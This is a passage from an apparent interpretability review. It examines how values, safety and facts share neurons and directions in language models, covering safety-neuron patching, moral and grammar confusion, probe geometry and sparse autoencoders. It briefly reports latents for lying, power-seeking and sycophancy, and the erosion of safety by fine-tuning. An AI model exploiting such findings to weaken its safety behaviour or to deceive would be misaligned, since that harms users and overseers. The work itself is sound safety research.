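The climate neurons deserve more attention than the odd ones. Schwartz's universalism includes concern for nature, so it makes sense that a neuron that responds to climate science would contribute to universalism. Suppressing that neuron to weaken universalism could plausibly change what the model says about carbon emissions. If so, the side effect would occur because the value and the facts are related in meaning, and a person could have predicted it.

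### Safety and helpfulness training use the same neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that two kinds of behaviour depend on the same neurons. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each further on human preferences for harmless responses. For each neuron, they calculated the typical difference (the root mean square) between its activation before and after the safety training, measured on the tokens of generated responses. They used the term "safety neurons" for the 20,000 that changed most, which make up 3 to 6 percent of the neurons in each model.

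To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which means running one model while replacing some of its activations with those of another. At every token, they replaced the 20,000 neurons' activations in the model from before safety training with those from the safety-trained model. The patched model reached over 90 percent of the safety-trained model's safety score, while patching random neurons had no such effect.

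Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with models trained on preferences for helpful responses, for good reasoning and for accurate information extraction. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the rankings of neurons for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much less with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and the helpfulness lists. If each list contained 20,000 of Llama-2's 352,256 neurons, only about 1,100 would be expected to appear on both by chance.

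They patched only these shared neurons, in both directions. Safety is measured by a cost, so a negative change means a safer model.

| Model | Patch | Change in cost | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful activations into the safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safe activations into the helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful activations into the safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
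| Mistral-7B | Safe activations into the helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful activations into the safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safe activations into the helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, one score improved and the other got worse. Safety and helpfulness therefore seem to require different activation patterns in the same neurons. Chen and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training.

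The helpfulness scores in this experiment came from a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer, so they measure predicted preference rather than knowledge. The reward model scored answers to BeaverTails, a benchmark for provoking unsafe responses. Complying with such questions tends to look helpful but unsafe, and refusing the reverse, so some of the trade-off is built into the questions. The experiment shows that the two dispositions share neurons, but it does not show whether the more helpful model knew anything that the safer one did not.

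If anything, the low correlations with reasoning and information extraction suggest that safety is fairly separate from abilities. This evidence is weak too. The training set for one of the two reasoning rankings had only 984 examples, and Chen and colleagues attribute an anomalous result in Gemma to a small training set.

Their measure may also overstate the overlap. They trained with (IA)³, which multiplies each activation by a learned factor. A neuron with large activations will therefore show a large difference even if its factor hardly changes, whatever the training was for. This cannot fully explain the overlap, because it should have produced a similar overlap with reasoning. Chen and colleagues also point out that developers often retrain all of a model's weights, with unknown effects on safety neurons.

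### What neurons for facts have in common

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, searched for fact neurons in Llama-2-7B. They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model only had to produce a letter, and gave each neuron the score

w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w)(αw̄) dα,

where w̄ is the neuron's actual activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. The integral adds up how P changes as the activation grows from zero to w̄, so the score approximates how much the correct answer would lose if the neuron were silent. They then reduced the scores of neurons that kept appearing for unrelated questions, and removed the most frequent of these altogether.

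Those common neurons, which sit mainly in the top layer, promote option letters such as "A" and "B" and words such as "and" and "the". Leaving them out of the edits made the edits much more precise. On questions from school subjects such as biology and geography, suppressing the remaining neurons changed the probability of the correct answer 5.6 times as much for related questions as for unrelated ones. When the common neurons were suppressed too, the ratio was only 1.8. On facts about people and organisations in six languages, the ratio was 36 without the common neurons and 8.5 with them.

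Facts are entangled with other facts in a model's neurons, and much of this entanglement comes from neurons that help produce ordinary text. Even with those neurons excluded, suppressing the neurons for a school subject changed answers to unrelated questions nearly a fifth as much as answers to related ones. If an edit to value neurons disturbed facts to that extent, it would be no worse than an edit to facts.

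The lists of value neurons seem to include neurons that models use for writing in general. Han and colleagues found function-word neurons for several values in Llama-3.1-8B, and some of the strongest safety neurons in Llama-2 promote conjunctions, closing brackets or words about food. A simple count of neurons shared by values and facts would include many of these. Editing them could well damage both, but only because a model needs them to write about anything.

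Su and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by using Chen, Dejl and Toni's method as a baseline for their own. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.35 for openness to change when they edited the neurons that method selected, and 4.68 when they edited the neurons selected by their own. But they didn't compare which neurons the two methods selected. They also presumably ran the baseline method on questions about values, in which case we can't infer anything from the result about neurons for biology or geography.

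### Does a shared neuron mean superposition?

If a neuron carries both a value and a fact, superposition could be the reason. But this could also happen without any shortage of dimensions, if the value and the fact lie along perpendicular directions that are rotated relative to the neuron axes. There are at least two other explanations.

One reason features share neurons is chance. Lecomte and co-authors found features sharing neurons even when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and traced this to the random weights a network starts with. Because of these weights, each feature initially affects some neurons more than others. Pressure towards sparse activations then strengthens the largest of these effects and weakens the rest. If two features happen to affect the same neuron most, training can leave them both there.

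Such collisions can occur fairly often. If 1,000 features are each assigned at random to one of 14,336 neurons, about 35 pairs will share a neuron, even though there are 14 neurons for every feature. Like overlap caused by limited dimensions, this sharing should pair unrelated features and should change when training starts from a new random initialization. Chen, Wang and colleagues found almost the same safety neurons, with an overlap above 95 percent, in five training runs with different random seeds. But those runs all began from the same pretrained model. Pretraining had probably already determined most of what the neurons respond to, so the runs cannot show whether the sharing was accidental.

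The other explanation is that the neuron represents a word. Han and colleagues list a neuron for tradition in the first few layers of Qwen2.5-7B that responds to "standard". Because the word appears in discussions of moral standards, technical standards and standard deviations, someone who sorted the neuron's top excerpts by topic would conclude that it mixes ethics, engineering and statistics, when it carries a single feature, the identity of the word. "Right", "power", "interest" and "security" could lead to the same mistake. To check for this, a researcher can compare the neuron's response to one word used in different senses with its response to different words used in the same sense. A neuron that responds to the word rather than the sense is not evidence that the network has packed several concepts together.

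Suppressing a neuron for the word "standard" might still affect both moral and technical text. The editor would have to deal with this side effect whatever its cause, but the remedy would depend on the cause. More dimensions might relieve superposition and would make accidental collisions rarer, but the model would still represent words that appear in both kinds of text.

### What a direct test would need

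Two of the studies checked for damage to general abilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, an average of how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles. Patching the safety neurons left perplexity at 5.4 in the instruction-trained Llama-2 and raised it from 5.1 to 5.6 in the base model. But an average can hide the loss of particular facts. If an edit made one token in every thousand a hundred times less likely, perplexity would rise only from 5.40 to about 5.42.

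When Han and colleagues steered more strongly with their value directions, value expression rose and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell. They therefore chose the greatest strength that lowered the score by less than 5 points. But the total score does not show which facts steering affected, and strong steering in any direction can weaken a model's performance. The result also concerns directions, not individual neurons.

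The missing experiment for neurons is fairly simple. Researchers would select value neurons and fact neurons in the same model and count those on both lists. Two random lists of 57 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would share 0.2 neurons on average, so even three or four in common would be far more than chance predicts. However, function-word neurons and neurons with large activations could easily produce an overlap of that size. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between value neurons and the neurons for an unrelated skill, such as punctuation.

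The researchers would then edit only the shared neurons and test individual facts, some related to the value and some not. They would also need to edit an equal number of other neurons that are about as active, since silencing highly active neurons may harm recall even if they have nothing to do with values.

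## Do value directions overlap with other directions, and is superposition the cause?

Two features can share every neuron and still have directions that do not overlap. So if the directions for a value and a fact do overlap, shared neurons cannot be the reason. Researchers have to estimate directions from example texts, though, and badly chosen texts can produce an overlap that the model does not have.

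In the studies of moral sentences below, the value-relevant feature is ethical evaluation. In the study of harmful prompts, it is harm.

### How to estimate a direction and judge an overlap

The simplest estimate is a difference of means, the method behind the morality vector. If μ₊ and μ₋ are a model's average activations on sentences with and without some property, the estimate is

d = μ₊ − μ₋.

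A linear probe instead learns weights that classify the sentences. In the textbook case, where both groups spread around their averages in the same way, with covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The factor Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of d that lie in directions where activations also vary for other reasons. So d includes every average difference between the groups, while w gives more weight to the differences that reliably separate them. In Garg and colleagues' terms, d is closer to a feature's representation vector and w is closer to its probe vector.

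The measured overlap between value directions can depend a lot on how the directions are estimated. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, estimated directions for six kinds of moral concern using both differences of means and probes. The two estimates for the same concern had a cosine of only about 0.7. At the first layer, the average cosine between different concerns was 0.41 with differences of means and 0.22 with probes.

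Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.022, but this is too low a baseline for judging overlap, because contrasting two concepts with the same neutral sentences also raises their cosine. The two directions are then d₁ = μ₁ − μ₀ and d₂ = μ₂ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the concepts and μ₀ is the average for the neutral sentences. Both contain −μ₀, so their cosine is ½ when the three averages are perpendicular and equally long. Reblitz-Richardson deliberately produced almost exactly this effect. Directions for six non-moral concepts, all contrasted with the same 40 neutral sentences, had an average cosine of 0.53. When each example had its own matched neutral sentence, the average for non-moral concepts was 0.013.

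Noise in the estimated directions shrinks the measured cosine between them. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.7 with its true direction, and the errors are independent, the measured cosine is only about half the true one. The best baseline is therefore a set of unrelated concepts, measured in the same way as the concepts of interest.

An overlap above this baseline could come from the limited number of dimensions, or the two concepts could be related in meaning or appear in the same texts, as yachts and tax evasion might. The example sentences could also differ in something besides the intended property, which would distort the estimated directions. If limited dimensions are the cause, the toy model suggests there would be many small overlaps between unrelated features, some positive and some negative.

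### Bad deeds, bad grammar and low prices

Cho and colleagues asked whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. They started with 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 describes the same acts but adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

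People's average ratings of morality and grammar, from 41 raters per sentence, were almost uncorrelated (.05). For Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was .46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects that, as printed, contains a small error.

Morality influenced Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected its moral ratings. Its moral ratings correlated at .97 with people's moral ratings and at .05 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at .74 with people's grammar ratings, but also at .43 with their moral ratings. Morality influenced its price ratings even more, which correlated at .73 with morality and at only .2 to .3 with the actual price.

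Moral and grammar ratings might correlate simply because the model gives unusual sentences lower ratings, whether the act or the grammar is odd. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity. It was only weakly related to the moral ratings (−.15), and in a subset of sentences matched for perplexity, moral and grammar ratings still correlated at .40. They also report a correlation of .0491 after adjusting for perplexity, with p below .001. With 68 sentences, a correlation that small would have a p-value of about .7, so the intended figure was presumably .491.

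A watch's price is an attribute of an object, so this report counts it as a factual feature, although the study treats price as another kind of value. The price ratings are therefore the closest thing in the study to a value distorting a judgement of fact.

Intervening on the morality vector did not consistently change the model's ratings of animal sizes, state temperatures or the wetness of weather, the three attributes with no significant link to the vector. However, the model rated these attributes without any moral context, whereas the objects it priced appeared in stories about rescue and theft. A fair control would put the animals, states and weather in similar stories. Without that control, we can't tell whether the intervention affects price because price resembles a value or because the model judged it in a moral context.

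The instruction to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good" may also have contributed, because a weak model might take it as a question about how good the events in the sentence are. Nobody asked people to rate the prices, so there is no human baseline for how much a moral scene affects price ratings.

Many stronger models did not confuse grammar or price with morality. For Claude Opus 4.6, grammar ratings correlated with morality at .06 and price ratings at .00.

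### The same pattern in the activations

Cho and colleagues then estimated vectors for morality, grammar and price at each layer of nine open-weight models, using differences of means of the last-token activations. They projected their test sentences onto each vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between projections onto the morality and grammar vectors was strongest at layer 21, where it reached .75.

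The pattern was lopsided here too. Projections onto the morality vector depended on morality and not significantly on grammar, while projections onto the grammar vector depended on both. In fact, morality explained more of the variation along the grammar vector than the grammatical errors did. (The appendix has two versions of this analysis. The ratio is about 3 to 1 in one and 1.4 to 1 in the other.)

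A correlation of .75 between projections does not mean a cosine of .75 between directions. Suppose the grammar direction has a cosine c with the morality direction, and a sentence has grammar strength s and moral strength m. Then the two readings are

grammar reading = s + cm, morality reading = m + cs.

If s and m vary equally across the sentences, a correlation of .75 requires a cosine of about .45. If m varies five times as much as s, a cosine of about .21 is enough. A difference that large is plausible, since the sentences range from organ donation to mass murder, while their grammar ranges only from correct to clumsy.

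This would also explain why the influence goes only one way, even though cosine is symmetric. If c = .21 and morality (m) varies five times as much as grammar, morality accounts for about half of the variation in the grammar reading, while grammar accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the morality reading. A value that varies strongly could therefore disturb a weakly represented fact while the fact barely affects the value.

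The projections for price are harder to interpret. At layer 9 of Qwen2.5-7B, projections onto the morality and price vectors correlated at .37. But according to the appendix, projections onto the price vector at that layer varied strongly with the morality of the sentence (F = 74) and not significantly with the price of the object (F = 2.5). This looks like a contaminated estimate. The price vector came from contrasting bare names, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg, and there is little reason to expect the last token of a long sentence about a crime to represent the price of a clock mentioned earlier.

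In the middle layers the correlation changes sign, reaching −.80 at layer 17, although the model's price ratings rise with morality. If the price ratings came from this vector at layer 17, the model would rate objects near crimes as more expensive, so the ratings presumably come from something else.

The morality vector may also be mixed with other concepts. In the examples Cho and colleagues print from their contrast set, the harmful acts involve a nuclear device, a swarm of nanobots, a hacked missile system, an engineered virus and a deepfake. The good acts involve carrying water, hiding a child and running into a burning building. The difference between the averages must therefore include some of the difference between advanced technology and physical courage. The vector does predict people's moral ratings of other scenarios, but it could do so and still contain much besides morality.

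### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether moral activations affect the other ratings, Cho and colleagues changed the activations along the unit morality direction v while the model was rating sentences:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v.

Setting α = 1 removes the direction. They found that this had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they used α = 2, which reverses the projection. For example, a sentence that scored 3 along v then scores −3. They call this double ablation.

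Reversal at some layers made grammar and price ratings more accurate. The correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings and actual prices rose from .20 to as much as .55. Grammar ratings improved with reversal in the middle layers. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B were similar. This is good evidence that moral information interfered with both judgements.

It is less clear that overlap between two directions was responsible. If the model read grammar as s + cm, the edit would turn the reading into

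s(1 − αc²) + (1 − α)cm.

Removal (α = 1) would eliminate the moral distortion. Reversal (α = 2) would restore it at full size with the opposite sign, so that good deeds lowered the grammar ratings. The ratings should then be about as inaccurate as they were before the intervention, but they became more accurate.

One possible explanation is that the estimated vector, v, carries only part of the moral signal. If it carries half of what reaches the grammar judgement, removing it leaves half of the distortion, and reversing it cancels the other half. The moral ratings also support this explanation. If v were the only carrier of morality, reversing it should have made the correlation with people's moral ratings strongly negative, but the correlation only fell from .92 to .68. The model evidently represents morality along other directions too, so the angle between one morality vector and one fact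 vector may understate how entangled morality and factual knowledge are.

The improvement could also come from a later computation that the ratings share. All the ratings used a scale from −10 to 10, so the model may have one mechanism that turns "good" into a high number, whatever the question. Moral activations could feed into that mechanism even if the directions for morality and price were perpendicular.

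### Does model size rule out superposition?

If models confuse kinds of goodness because they have too few dimensions, larger models should confuse them less. Cho and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Across models, the size of the confusion correlated with parameter count at .03 for grammar and −.08 for price, and with the width of the residual stream at −.05 and −.10. The researchers conclude that superposition is probably not the cause.

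This is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 20 of the models have open weights. With 20 independent models, a measured correlation of −.05 is compatible with true values from about −.48 to .40, and the uncertainty here is larger because most of the models belong to a few families. The models also vary much less in width than in size. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so a model with ten times the parameters may be only two or three times as wide. That would shrink random overlaps by about 30 to 40 percent, which differences in training could easily hide.

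Those differences are large. The correlation between price ratings and morality is .24 in one version of Mistral Small and .63 in another, though both have 24 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family should remove some of this variation, and the appendix has the figures needed for that comparison.

| Family | Smaller and larger model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality |
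|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 72B | .45, .37 | .73, .57 |
| Qwen3 | 8B, 32B | .20, .04 | .66, .34 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B, 27B | .37, .31 | .42, .56 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | .41, .40 | .89, .14 |

The confusion is smaller in the larger model in seven of the eight comparisons. This would be expected if limited dimensions caused the confusion, but the larger models are also better at the task. The correlation between price ratings and actual prices is .03 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and .81 for the largest. A model that cannot estimate prices may instead rate how pleasant the sentence is. Not all weak models do this, since GPT-4o mini's price ratings correlate at .48 with price and at .00 with morality. The confusion also does not always shrink with size within a family. The correlations rise again to .17 and .53 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

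It would only partly weaken the size argument if larger models also represented more features, which could make them just as crowded as smaller ones. If features lie in random directions, the typical cosine between any two depends only on the model's width, not on how many other features there are. Crowding would keep that cosine high only if models packed features into tight groups, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did, or if more features were active at once in larger models.

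A more serious problem is that the size comparison uses ratings, which measure internal overlap only indirectly. Morality barely influences Qwen3-32B's grammar ratings (.04), yet at layer 28 a sentence's morality still clearly affects its projection onto the grammar vector (F = 10, p < .001). Cho and colleagues found the strongest correlation at this layer, so this result overstates the typical effect. Even so, a model can evidently have overlapping projections and still answer correctly, perhaps because its later layers correct for the overlap.

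Their data contain a better argument against a shortage of dimensions as the cause of the overlap. Across more than 30 chat models, the correlations with morality run from .04 to .56 for grammar and from about −.04 to .89 for price, so none is strongly negative. If the overlap were an accident of packing, its sign should vary between separately trained models, and some should rate crimes as more grammatical than rescues, or objects near crimes as more expensive than objects near rescues. Related meaning would better explain the pattern, and so would co-occurrence in the internet text that all these models learn from.

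Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the ambiguity of words like "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and bargains. Models that had only been pretrained also showed the overlap, so it doesn't require later training on human preferences. Limited dimensions could still play a role, because correlated features in the toy networks ended up side by side only when there was too little room to keep them perpendicular. It may be that features overlap only when dimensions are scarce, and that related meaning determines which ones do.

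### Six moral directions with a common part

Reblitz-Richardson measured directions more carefully, though only in models from the OLMo family. Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, he trained a linear probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, using 32 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair matched in length, structure and topic.

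In the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another, roughly twelve times the typical size for random directions. The cosines were positive for all 15 pairs. Six non-moral probes, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013 with one another.

The 0.013 in this comparison describes how the non-moral directions relate to each other, so it doesn't show that moral directions are nearly perpendicular to non-moral ones. We can't tell from it whether the direction for care overlaps with the direction for sentiment or topic, let alone with the direction for a fact.

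Packing by chance can hardly explain the cosine of 0.26. If each of the 15 cosines were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, all of them would be positive about once in 33,000 times. The cosine also barely changes with width. In OLMo-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions instead of 2,048, it was 0.24 at a comparable depth, a drop of 8 percent, whereas chance overlaps would have shrunk by 29 percent.

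Changes during training also suggest that a shortage of dimensions isn't the cause of the overlap. Reblitz-Richardson examined 37 checkpoints of the 1B model. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, and then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. A shortage of dimensions would probably have made the overlap grow as the model learned more features. Instead, the model seems to have learned something common to all moral text early on and then gradually separated the different moral concerns.

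The common part could represent morality, but it could also represent emotion, because the moral sentences are probably more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not run the obvious control, a set of probes for different kinds of emotional but non-moral text. It is equally hard to tell whether the directions overlap because their concepts are related in meaning or because the concepts often appear together, since text about cruelty tends to be about injustice too.

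The estimates are also uncertain. A probe for 2,048 dimensions has 2,049 parameters, far too many for 64 sentences to determine. He retrained each probe on random resamples of the same pairs, and in the middle and later layers the new directions had cosines above 0.8 with the originals. But the resamples reuse the same sentences, so any quirk those sentences share will affect the new directions too.

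In a harsher test, Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the six directions in the 7B model from a second dataset of 30 published vignettes, five for each concern, using differences of means. The new direction for care had a cosine of only 0.19 with the old one, and the cosines for the other five concerns ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The vignette directions for different concerns had average cosines with one another of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. So directions for different concerns estimated from the same texts were more similar than directions for the same concern estimated from different texts.

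Some of this was to be expected. Using only five vignettes makes the estimate noisy, which lowers the agreement between datasets, and the vignettes shared a single neutral baseline, which raises the cosines among them. The agreement is also well above chance. Still, when someone measures the angle between one estimate of "care" and one estimate of a fact, a different set of sentences might give a different angle.

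### Harmful and useful prompts in the same subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach the most pessimistic conclusion. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, they study five Llama and Qwen models and argue that safety is so entangled with general learning that no linear method can isolate it.

Their test on activations compares whole subspaces. They ran models on 5,000 useful prompts from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each dataset they found the k directions that account for most of the size of the activations. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are these directions, the overlap is

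‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the numerator adds up the squared cosines between all pairs of directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, and 1 if one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

All the datasets overlapped more than they would by chance. In some models, one of the two harmful datasets overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful dataset. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that models have no separate region for harmful content.

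That may be true of regions, but it is weak evidence about directions. Harmful and harmless prompts could vary along the same 100 directions, because both are English text with syntax, topics and names, while harmful prompts are also shifted slightly along a 101st. The subspaces that capture most of the activations would then be nearly identical, with an overlap close to 1, yet a probe along the 101st direction could classify every prompt correctly. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is such a shift, computed as a difference between averages, so the two results are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues also do not mention subtracting the average activation before measuring overlap. If they did not subtract it, part of the overlap may reflect an average that all prompts share.

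Their experiments on weights are more relevant to editing. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with harmful examples mixed in, then kept only the part of the weight change along the main directions of earlier safety or alignment training. As they kept more directions, harmfulness and accuracy on mathematics rose together. In Qwen2.5-3B, keeping half the directions preserved about a third of the gain in accuracy and two fifths of the increase in harmfulness. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have affected harmfulness far more than mathematics.

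Ponkshe and colleagues interpret them as directions along which any change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour. This is entanglement through shared machinery, and explaining it requires neither crowding nor related meaning. The mathematics score also reflects a skill that the fine-tuning was teaching, so it does not show whether removing the harmful part would make the model lose any facts it already knew.

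### How close the evidence comes to facts

None of these three studies measured the angle between a moral or harm direction and a direction for truth or for facts about particular entities. The closest Cho and colleagues came to such a fact was price, and their price vector hardly tracked prices in the sentences that mattered. Gilg and colleagues' finding that a preference vector separates true statements from false ones is still the most suggestive result on truth, but they measured a gap between projections rather than an angle.

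Researchers could measure the overlap between truth and value directions without much difficulty. They could write statements that vary independently in truth and in how welcome they are, such as true and false claims about a cure and about a massacre. They could then estimate a truth direction and a moral evaluation direction, each from a balanced half of the statements, and compare the cosine between them with the cosines for unrelated pairs of concepts. Without this balance, a truth direction estimated from mostly cheerful facts would partly represent cheerfulness.

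### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why directions overlap, researchers would need to control a model's training data. They could invent several hundred chemical compounds, half lethal and half harmless, and train small language models on data that includes texts about them. Within each half, some compounds would appear mainly in crime stories and the rest in ordinary settings such as laboratory manuals. Some harmless compounds, such as a dye popular with smugglers, would then appear mostly near wrongdoing, while some lethal ones, such as a solvent, mostly would not.

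The researchers would train models with, say, 512 and 2,048 dimensions on the same data, from several random starting points. They would estimate a direction for harmful requests from sentences that mention none of the compounds, then repeat this with sentences by a different writer. They would measure the cosine similarity between this direction and the direction for each compound. The expected results depend on what causes the overlap.

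| Cause of overlap | Compounds that overlap with harm | In a wider model | From a new random start | With new example sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited dimensions | Any, with either sign | Shrinks | Changes | Stays |
| Related meaning | The lethal ones | Mostly stays | Stays | Stays |
| Co-occurrence | Those in crime stories | Mostly stays | Stays | Stays |
| Contaminated estimate | Any that share the stray property | Stays | Stays | Changes |

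If the overlaps come from chance packing, the typical cosine should fall from about 0.044 in the narrow models to 0.022 in the wide ones. A few hundred compounds would be enough to detect this drop, because the experiment measures the spread of cosines across many pairs. Several causes could also act together. If the lethal compounds overlapped with harm in the narrow models but much less in the wide ones, the likely explanation would be that features with related meanings are the ones that share directions when dimensions are scarce.

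Meaning and co-occurrence can never be fully separated, because a language model learns that a compound is lethal from the words around its name. The crime stories would have to avoid saying what the compounds do, and the manuals would have to state the danger without describing any wrongdoing. The researchers should also steer the models along the harm direction and ask factual questions about the compounds. If the answers changed for compounds whose directions did not overlap with the harm direction, a later computation would have to be the cause.

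A version that takes less work could use the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model is twice as wide, and both were trained on similar text. Researchers would only have to add probes for truth and for ordinary facts to the existing moral probes. They could then measure the missing angles between value and fact directions at two widths, though they could not separate the effects of meaning from those of co-occurrence.

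## Do sparse autoencoders recover value features as separate units?

When researchers estimate a direction for a value from example texts, the direction can also pick up whatever else those texts have in common. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead divide a model's activations into parts before anyone has named a concept, and researchers then search those parts for values. If one part carried only a value, researchers could perhaps change it without disturbing the model's factual knowledge.

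The value-relevant features in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet below represent harm and dispositions such as deception, while those in the two later studies of moral judgement represent ethical evaluation.

### How an SAE works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy the activations x at one point in a language model. Its hidden units are called latents. The encoder gives latent i the activation

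fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is the direction the latent reads and bᵢ is a bias, as in the toy networks. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction the latent writes. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than x has dimensions.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

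‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active latent, so training favours reconstructions that use few of them. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

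The pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks shows how a sparse autoencoder can undo superposition. Five features share two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose one feature represents harm and is the only one active, at strength 1. The projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero removes the interference and leaves 0.69 on the harm latent. A decoder direction of length 1.45 then restores the signal to 1. The autoencoder now represents the features with five separate numbers instead of two shared ones, so an editor could set harm to zero.

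In the same pentagon, an SAE can mistake two other features for harm. If harm is absent but the features on either side of it are both active, their sum points exactly along the harm direction, with length 0.62. The SAE's harm unit then activates, and the units for the two features that are present do not. Even a perfect search for the fewest features that explain the activations would make this mistake, because harm alone explains them completely. Such coincidences should be rarer in thousands of dimensions. But a real SAE also has to learn the directions, and its loss doesn't measure whether they are the ones the language model uses.

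### The latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 it was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

The latents that Templeton and colleagues found included ones for lying and power-seeking, sycophancy, slurs and subtler bias, security holes in code, and dangerous content such as bioweapons production. Changing these latents' activations changed the model's output. But they warned against reading much into the latents' existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that responds to text about deception might be a factual feature for the topic and have little effect on whether the model deceives anyone.

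Researchers have found that some sparse autoencoder latents respond both to concrete instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, such as insecure code and an essay about insecure code. Suppressing such a latent to stop a model from writing insecure code might also make the model worse at recognising it.

Even a large dictionary can lack latents for some concepts. In the largest one, about 65 percent of the latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts required larger dictionaries to have their own latents. A rare form of cruelty might therefore have no latent of its own even if the model represents it.

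### Latents that point along a moral direction

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* started from a value and looked for latents that match it. The study covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used five of the six foundations in Moral Foundations Theory, leaving out liberty. For each foundation, the researchers computed a moral vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on roughly 200 scenarios that breach the foundation and on a similar number that breach only a social norm. They used public SAEs for four of the models. At every fourth layer, they calculated the cosine between the moral vector and each latent's decoder direction, and kept the ten latents with the highest cosines.

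To find out what the latents respond to, they collected the web passages that activated each one most strongly. GPT-5.1 then labeled each latent and assigned it a foundation if it found good evidence for one, and five human reviewers checked the assignments. The labels below are slightly shortened.

| Foundation | Model | Layer | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23 | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity |
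| Care | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27 | Definitions and examples of empathy and compassion |
| Care | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 | Low-calorie, nutrient-dense food |
| Authority | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | "The Government" as an actor or subject |
| Authority | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | Assistants and assistant job titles |
| Fairness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 | The strength and quality of evidence in studies |
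| Sanctity | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 | Health, immunity and purity from disease |

The latent for compassion is a plausible value feature. Several of the others seem to represent topics. Suppressing the government latent to make a model less deferential could easily change what it says about governments.

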